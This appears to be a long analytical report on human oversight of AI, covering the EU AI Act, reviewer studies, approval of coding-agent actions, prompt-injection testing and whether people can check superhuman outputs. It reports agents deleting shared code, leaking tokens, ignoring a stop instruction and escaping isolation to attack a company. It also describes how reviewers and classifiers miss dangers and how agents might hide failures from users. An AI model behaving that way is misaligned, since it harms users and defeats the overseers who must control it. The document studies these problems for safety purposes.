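The list has no counterpart to the remaining condition, fitting intentions. It also does not require anyone to approve each decision. A system that acts by itself can comply as long as someone can watch it, overrule it and stop it, so the law often accepts a human on the loop. Many harmful actions may then take effect before a reviewer sees them.

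Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects, is an exception. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each person alone would accept 30 out of 100 false matches. Both would accept about 9 if their errors are independent, but they could accept as many as 30 if the same resemblances fool them both.

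EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate. It is not clear that the police can do without a second check. In London, officers using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

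According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Otherwise it may organise its staff as it likes.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) describes what can happen without these requirements. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, the alarm system, which did not use AI, displayed the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. He phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. He then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, but the manager did not answer. More than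 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade. The system had detected the fire and a human was in the loop, but he lacked training and support and may have doubted his authority.

Neither article's duties apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published that law on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For the stand-alone systems in Annex III, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

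Some guidance has appeared in the meantime. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on the Act's transparency duties. The Commission will also issue guidelines on risk and quality management, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, addresses Article 14 itself in its *Human Oversight Guideline*, but this is national guidance and refers to the June 2024 text.

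### Ability or result

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which suggests a result, but it doesn't set the share of harmful outputs that reviewers must catch. A provider could supply a clear display, an override button and a good manual without anyone knowing whether reviewers catch 90 per cent of harmful outputs or 20. While the Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for a test of how much reviewers catch, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 contains one.

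The clause on automation bias shows the gap most clearly. It requires the system to help reviewers "remain aware" of the bias, but the medical experiments give little reason to think awareness is enough.

The article's lack of a fixed detection rate is defensible. It has to cover both software that ranks job applicants and software that controls a power grid, and no single rate would suit both. A provider also can't guarantee how a customer's staff will perform. A law could still require companies to measure the detection rate and disclose it.

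For some risks, though, measurement is difficult. In the heart-sound experiment, the researchers knew which recordings were abnormal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and for rights there may be no known right answer to check against. Suppose a provider has designed a hiring tool to satisfy a statistical measure of fairness. The reviewer is supposed to protect candidates under EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. If experts disagree about whether a shortlist is discriminatory, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer who accepted it deferred to the tool or made a defensible judgement. A company could still test reviewers on clear cases, such as a tool that marks applicants down for being women.

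### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the stronger objection that rules like these can do harm by making poor systems acceptable. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The survey includes the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act but predates the final text.

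Green argues that all three approaches fail. An organisation can get around a ban on solely automated decisions, such as the one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by having someone approve the machine's output. (The EU's Court of Justice has since made this harder. Chiodo and colleagues describe a case it treated as solely automated, in which a lender relied heavily on an agency's credit score.) Giving people discretion to override the machine often makes matters worse. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents defined "meaningful" input, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

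His best example of how oversight can excuse a system is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, judges need to know whether it is accurate and fair. Because the court relied on judges' discretion, it could approve the program without deciding whether it was accurate and fair.

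In a second example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators did handle the case badly, but they also served as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking blame that would otherwise have fallen on those who had chosen the system.

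Green gives fairly strong evidence that people, on average, oversee algorithms badly, although he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His claim that oversight rules lead to the use of bad systems is harder to prove. His examples show courts and agencies using human review to justify a tool, but not that they would have rejected the tool without that justification.

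The criticism also applies less to the AI Act than to the GDPR, because a high-risk system with a reviewer still has to meet the Act's other requirements. But Article 14 relies on the reviewer most where those requirements leave a risk in place. The operators Bainbridge described were in much the same position, since they were left with the tasks the designer could not automate.

Green would keep human review but require government agencies to show that it works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. He thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, should be banned however accurate the technology becomes. For other uses, how much people should be involved depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows fixed rules, the agency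 can mostly automate it, and too much human involvement may even lower the quality of decisions. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs judgement, people should decide alone. If only one of these conditions holds, people should still decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The experiments would begin with laypeople, because such studies are quick and cheap, and continue with the officials who would use the tool. Without evidence, oversight would be presumed not to work. If the results were good, the agency would publish them and seek approval from the public or an elected body, then keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required similar approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

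Gathering the evidence would be slow, and in the meantime the agency's staff would go on making decisions that may be no better and that nobody has tested either. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. The evidence also goes out of date as the system changes, so the agency would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each major update.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

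The Commission's Joint Research Centre has run an experiment of roughly the kind Green wants, and the EDPS cites it as evidence against relying on oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues give the details in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew. In Italy and Germany, 528 people added up numbers for five minutes, a task that stood in for work. To simulate repaying a loan, they also played a game in which they received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return. The researchers trained AI systems on the results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" version, which could use neither, was less accurate, at 84.5 per cent against about 91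 to 92 per cent for the generic one.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

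Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, but professionals using the generic AI discriminated against women, so human review failed to keep out the AI's bias. Those who decided alone also favoured Germans. The fair AI did not reduce this preference, and the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians as well. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent in all three groups, so human review also let in discrimination that the fair AI had been built to avoid.

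Surprisingly, blind obedience was not the cause. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether they had the fair or the biased version. Participants with the biased version favoured men much less than it would have by itself. But participants were just as likely to follow the fair version, and ignoring advice at random would also reduce the effect of a biased system.

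The experiment was in some ways unfair to the reviewers. They saw only six characteristics of each applicant, all of which the generic AI also had, so they could not add information from a conversation or a reference. Their pay rewarded them for picking good performers, not for treating applicants fairly. Real recruiters may well have similar incentives, so it matters that Article 14 does not address the reviewer's intentions. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

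The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That is a reasonable reading, but people can still make results fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, recruiters' lists were fairer than the AI's, and lists produced by combining the two were the fairest.

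### Three kinds of loop

Chiodo and colleagues complain that the law does not specify what kind of human involvement would count as effective. To distinguish the possibilities, they use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is the human reviewer, and T<sup>f</sup> denotes the program T running with a reviewer whose answers are given by the function f. They call a query "real" if the answer can change the final output, but they do not count the power to stop the program as a real query.

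| Kind of loop | Real queries | Formal counterpart | Planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the program | Total function | The program gives one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | Many-one reduction | The program offers several routes and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Turing reduction | The program asks when, why and with whom the driver is travelling, and may suggest the train |

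In trivial monitoring, the output depends only on the input, unless the person blocks it. Endpoint action and repeated questions are reductions, which means that the program solves its problem with help from a person who can solve a different one. With endpoint action, the person must be able to finish the job in one step. With repeated questions, the same person can help solve more kinds of problem.

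The formalism does not account for human limits. Asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions in a row is computationally equivalent to offering a single choice at the end between 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) options. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could make that choice sensibly.

Under one proposal, the law would require endpoint action as a minimum and ideally involved interaction. A bank employee who sees only a final credit score has little chance of noticing that it infringes someone's rights. If the program prompts the employee during the assessment to judge whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, the employee can object before the postcode affects the score.

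More interaction between a person and a program makes it harder to assign responsibility afterwards. If a person made one decision at the end, an investigator knows who made it. If the person and the program exchanged 50 messages, each message influenced the next, so it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. "Explainability" here covers both the employee's understanding during the work and an investigator's ability to explain the outcome afterwards. The employee understands more, because the program has to present its intermediate steps in a form that a person can answer, but the investigator finds the outcome harder to explain.

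"Unavoidable" seems too strong for this argument. With a complete log, an investigator could change one of the employee's answers, rerun a deterministic program, and see what it would have done, at least until it reached a question the employee hadn't answered. Each extra round makes this harder, but good records would still help.

When nobody can trace the cause of a harm, a court could divide the liability. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. A similar rule could stop a company from passing all the blame to its reviewer, though it is less clear what a court would measure instead of exposure time.

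The ranking of the three loops can mislead readers about safety because it is based on how much a person influences the output. A stop button counts as trivial in this scheme, yet it can prevent the harm completely if the reviewer presses it in time and stopping is safe. A recruiter who can influence a shortlist at many points can also make it less fair.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

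Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it did not reduce errors. Green's article sets out much of their case, although he rejects the policies built on it. A person who loses a benefit or is refused a loan may want to know why and to challenge the decision, and automated systems often give them no proper way to do so. Many people also find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. Some decisions require ethical judgement about a person's situation, which rules written in advance can't fully anticipate. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with the absence of bias.

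Accountability is also supposed to improve behaviour. The reasoning, given in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), is that if a human is in the loop, somebody will bear the consequences of a mistake and so has an incentive to prevent it. This works only if that person can do something about the mistake. Otherwise, making them accountable leaves those who chose the system under less pressure to fix it. Accountability may also push a reviewer towards agreeing with the machine, since an employee who wrongly overrules it is easier to blame than one who wrongly follows it. For many failures, the person to hold accountable is therefore the manager who bought the system or set the reviewer's workload.

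These are good reasons for involving people, but they call for different arrangements from a safety check. A reviewer meant to prevent harm has to act before the decision takes effect, and is useful in proportion to the harm they stop. Someone who hears appeals can act afterwards, if the decision can be reversed. An appeal may also bring in facts the system never had, such as a debt the applicant has already repaid. But appeals put the burden on the person affected, who may not know how to appeal or may already have lost a home by the time anyone responds. Under Article 26, deployers must at least tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them.

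The evidence needed is different too. A regulator can test whether a reviewer makes a system safer by planting errors for the reviewer to catch. To find out whether people can contest the system's decisions, the regulator would look at how many appeals receive a proper hearing, how long they take, and whether the person hearing them has the power to change the outcome. A welfare office could do well on all these measures even if its reviewers caught hardly any errors in advance. It would then have good reason to keep the reviewers, but not to claim that they make the system safe.

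## Approving the actions of coding agents

A company can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they stop. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic did this with 1,053 people who were approving the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Such agents work on a programmer's own computer, where they edit files and run commands that install software, move data or delete it. These actions can do damage that may never show in the finished code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's incident log. Agents deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change a production database.

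### What the user sees

When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared in March 2026, the agent still paused by default for the user's approval before every file edit and command, so the user was in the loop in the strict sense. Users who found the pauses tiresome could tell the agent not to ask again about a kind of command, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. They could also use a setting whose name begins with "dangerously" to switch off all the checks.

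Users often have little information about the action they are asked to approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, and previews of what will change mostly come with file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, the user has causal power, because refusing blocks the command, but poor epistemic access to what the command will do.

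Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. Some evidently chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. But 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so they were at least trying to save their attention for the riskier requests.

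### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. The company thinks many of them were clicking by reflex. They may well have been, but an approval rate can't show it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. If b is the share of prompts that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, then

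approval rate = 1 − b × d − (1 − b) × f

Measuring a user's attention requires knowing which prompts are harmful, because users with the same approval rate can differ in how many harmful prompts they catch. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A user who refuses both of them and 28 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97 per cent and a detection rate of 1. A user who refuses 30 harmless ones and approves both harmful ones has the same approval rate but a detection rate of 0. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

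### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired its testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block a command. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the other figures can be calculated.

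| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

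Adding a human check to the classifier would have helped very little, because the two were barely complementary. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught.

Real users might do better than these testers because they have their own projects to lose. They might also do worse, because real mistakes are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command and nobody tells users that they are being evaluated.

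A second experiment suggests that people can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance. Judging from Yan's figures, the first group stopped roughly 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, automated review 54 per cent and the rules 40 per cent. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

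One likely reason for the gap is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment should have been refused. Someone who keeps finding harmful actions has reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one among dozens of harmless ones. The experiments also differed in their participants, their tasks and what counted as harmful, so the frequency of harmful actions may not explain the whole gap. But this explanation fits the older research on vigilance, and ordinary work with a good agent resembles Anthropic's test more than Yan's.

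### Handing the approval to a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic acted on its results by making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, the classifier replaces the prompts and is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

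The 89 per cent figure needs to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100. The August post gives no such rate, but the March post gives one for an earlier version. That version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees, and a false alarm usually led to nothing worse than a second attempt. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks for some code to be cleaned up has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

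Anthropic also reports evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

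The company also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against the company's latest models without auto mode, so there was hardly anything for the classifier to stop.

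Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it benefits if people interrupt the agent less. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Outside firms tested the classifier by attacking it, but Anthropic made the comparison with human reviewers itself. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he points out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection, and for his own work he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

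Replacing the person also means trusting a second model. In March the classifier was a version of Claude, so it may miss some of the same dangers as the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but this doesn't help when both models miss a danger. While a tired programmer's lapse affects one project, a gap in the classifier exposes every user at once, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

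People still take part in this arrangement, but at a slower pace. Anthropic's staff choose the default rules, test the classifier on cases with known answers and correct it, and users can add their own rules. Manheim proposed something similar for systems too fast to supervise directly. According to the March post, auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. The experiment suggests that few people keep reading that carefully for long. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

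### Plans get more attention than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, and have to decide whether it matches what they wanted, which nobody knows better than they do. A permission request may be the hundredth that day, and to judge it they have to understand a command's side effects.

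The contrast suggests that human judgement is more useful for reviewing the aim and scope of a task than its individual steps. It does not show that people who read plans catch more harm. Someone may reject a plan because of a naming convention, so a high rejection rate, like a high approval rate, is weak evidence of how well reviewers detect harm.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51 per cent because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command.

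The survey also found that developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not necessarily review its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. Warning people about the danger therefore seems a poor remedy. However, the developers were reporting their own habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable.

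For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. These developers did much of their overseeing before the agent began. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, probably because the tasks were small enough that they could wait for the result. One developer also reported having to stop an agent that had gone astray and start again, because redirecting it did not get it back on track.

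Afterwards they reviewed the result, and some did so thoroughly. One said he or she read and approved every single line. But the interviews also revealed four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done;
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming summaries and changes for anything odd;
- trusting the agent in areas the developer did not know.

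Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more to read than developers can manage. That is fair, but the shortcuts fail in predictable places. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the silent defects that most participants missed had all passed the automatic checks. The last shortcut removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice an error by accident. One interviewee had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

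The first shortcut limits what a company can gain by asking users to approve plans instead of commands. A user who approves a good plan has checked only what the agent says it will do, and the agent may then do something else. A person or a program still has to compare its actions with the plan. Software could do much of this and alert the user when the agent departs from the plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59 per cent of developers who had stepped in because the agent changed too much wanted it to check with them whenever it did so.

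### How the work wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues treat approval fatigue as part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of an agent lose practice, and they also have to finish a task while guarding against the agent's mistakes, so every careful check delays the task.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that comes from training. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to improve their systems, and a tired user is likely to approve whatever reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less careful. An agent that could predict what its user won't inspect might confine its failures to those parts of the work. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have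 not measured it, but each step is plausible.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction: the user records a view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change his or her mind.
- Better choice of decisions: the agent asks only about actions that need judgement, and presents related changes together.
- Monitoring: the employer tracks how long reviews take and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
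- Training: people regularly do the work without the agent.
- Scheduling: reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- Role design: the reviewer knows the field and does not profit from approving.

Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested with coding agents. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can expose a weakness that approval rates don't reveal. In the heart-sound experiment, doctors who committed themselves first did no better, which is a reason to doubt that the first kind of friction helps. Breaks may help, since the testers' detection rate fell as prompts accumulated. But even early in a session they missed about five dangerous commands out of six, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers.

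Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know their employer measures review time can learn to wait before clicking. Several of the remedies also cost money. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive of a database company, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. A company that pays this much for oversight will want to know which reviews prevent problems.

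Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better tools, with clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. They partly agree, but reply that people seldom study explanations in detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who lacks the skill. This answers the objection well for tools that give the user more to read.

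The argument is weaker against a classifier, which spares the user most of the reading and can do better than a tired person without being perfect. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their own remedies, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to leave to the person. If the classifier handles the routine commands, the user sees fewer cases, and more doubtful ones, which should help them stay attentive. But the user also loses touch with what the agent normally does, which is the same problem Bainbridge's operators had.

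### Actions that never reach a person

These detection rates apply only to actions that reach a reviewer, and many of a coding agent's actions do not. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost anything.

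If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, the unchecked quarter alone would reduce coverage to 0.75. With the testers' detection rate, 90 of 100 dangerous commands would then pass instead of 86. With the classifier's rate, 33 would pass instead of 11. Gaps in coverage therefore matter more when the reviewer is good. This is presumably why auto mode sets aside the broadest of the users' rules, so that those commands reach the classifier. However, as Anthropic described it in March, edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier, because the user can review and undo them later.

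In auto mode the user is on the loop at most. Experienced users already seem to have been moving in that direction. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a study by Anthropic found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newer users but interrupted the agent more often. That could be a sensible exchange if they are watching when it matters and the agent stops when interrupted. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. An agent may fail to follow an instruction in plain language, but a permission check in the surrounding software can block the action.

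Rules set in advance could cover more actions without tiring anyone, but people are reluctant to decide in advance. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide case by case. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

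A person cannot approve every action when many agents work at once. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No person was approving their actions, and nobody could have at that volume and speed. Reading the messages and files at 10 seconds each would have taken one person more than 190 hours, and the attack lasted about three days. A more attentive reviewer could not have kept up, but limits on what the agents could reach, of the kind Willison prefers, might have helped.

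In a test by the UK AI Security Institute the same month, a person did stop a harmful change. An outside maintainer, who decides which changes go into a piece of software, refused it. The change needed the maintainer's consent to take effect, so human review covered every change at that point. The maintainer also wasn't waiting for the agent to finish a task, unlike a user who approves commands to get on with the work. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch harmful changes, and a maintainer who received hundreds of changes from agents every week might tire of them as Anthropic's testers did.

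## Judging answers that the judge could not have produced

Most testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment could probably have recognised the danger by reading the command carefully. But people also ask AI systems for work they could not have done themselves, such as a new mathematical proof or an analysis of thousands of documents. Even a rested, careful reviewer may not know whether such work is right.

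### Whether checking is easier than producing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the pessimistic case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with broad abilities well beyond those of people, would consider options that people never think of. Its outputs would take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. Its most valuable plans would rely on facts that people don't know, so people could not work out the consequences. If the system knew that people were inspecting its outputs, it could choose outputs that misled them. Yudkowsky concludes that any output powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI would be impossible for people to check beforehand.

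Yudkowsky compares the reviewer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design of an air conditioner. That person would not understand why cold air comes out, because the design uses physics that nobody knew at the time. They could still switch the machine on and feel the cold air, since testing a result often takes much less knowledge than understanding how it comes about. But some plans can't be tested without carrying them out and can't be undone afterwards, and these worry Yudkowsky most.

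Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks the claim that people could not check such outputs is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. A customer can test whether a new chip works by running programs on it, without knowing how to design one.

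Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suspects that Christiano's underlying intuition is the stronger claim that checking is generally easy. An analysis that takes 1,000 hours to produce might take only 100 to check, but that is still too long for a reviewer with one afternoon. Knowing what to look for may also be most of the expertise. A customer who orders an app can see whether it runs, but needs a security specialist to notice that it leaks passwords. Even specialists can take a long time to find an honest mistake. The one in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for 11 years.

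Deception makes checking even harder, because someone hiding a flaw needs only one good hiding place, while the inspector has to search everywhere. Christiano answers that someone else can find the flaw and explain it to the inspector. Following that explanation is easier than building a convincing fake. Whether this works depends on whether anyone, perhaps another AI system, can be relied on to find flaws and report them honestly.

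### A proof and a policy analysis

Mathematics has the clearest cases of answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Formal proofs extend this to much harder problems. In a language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks all the steps. A person who could never have found the proof, and can't follow it, can still rely on the result.

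A person still has to read the theorem, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If the author has defined "prime number" so loosely that every odd number counts, a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes becomes almost trivial, and the program will accept it. But the statement and its definitions may fill one page even when the proof fills a thousand, so the reviewer has little to check, however clever the proof is.

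A 200-page analysis of whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre is harder to judge. A reviewer can look up the figures and repeat the calculations, but the analysis can mislead even if they are all correct, because it may compare the city with unsuitable examples or leave out a study that points the other way. No program can check for this, since people don't agree on exactly what a good policy analysis must contain. The city could try the policy, but the results would take time, and even after five years experts may disagree about what the charge caused.

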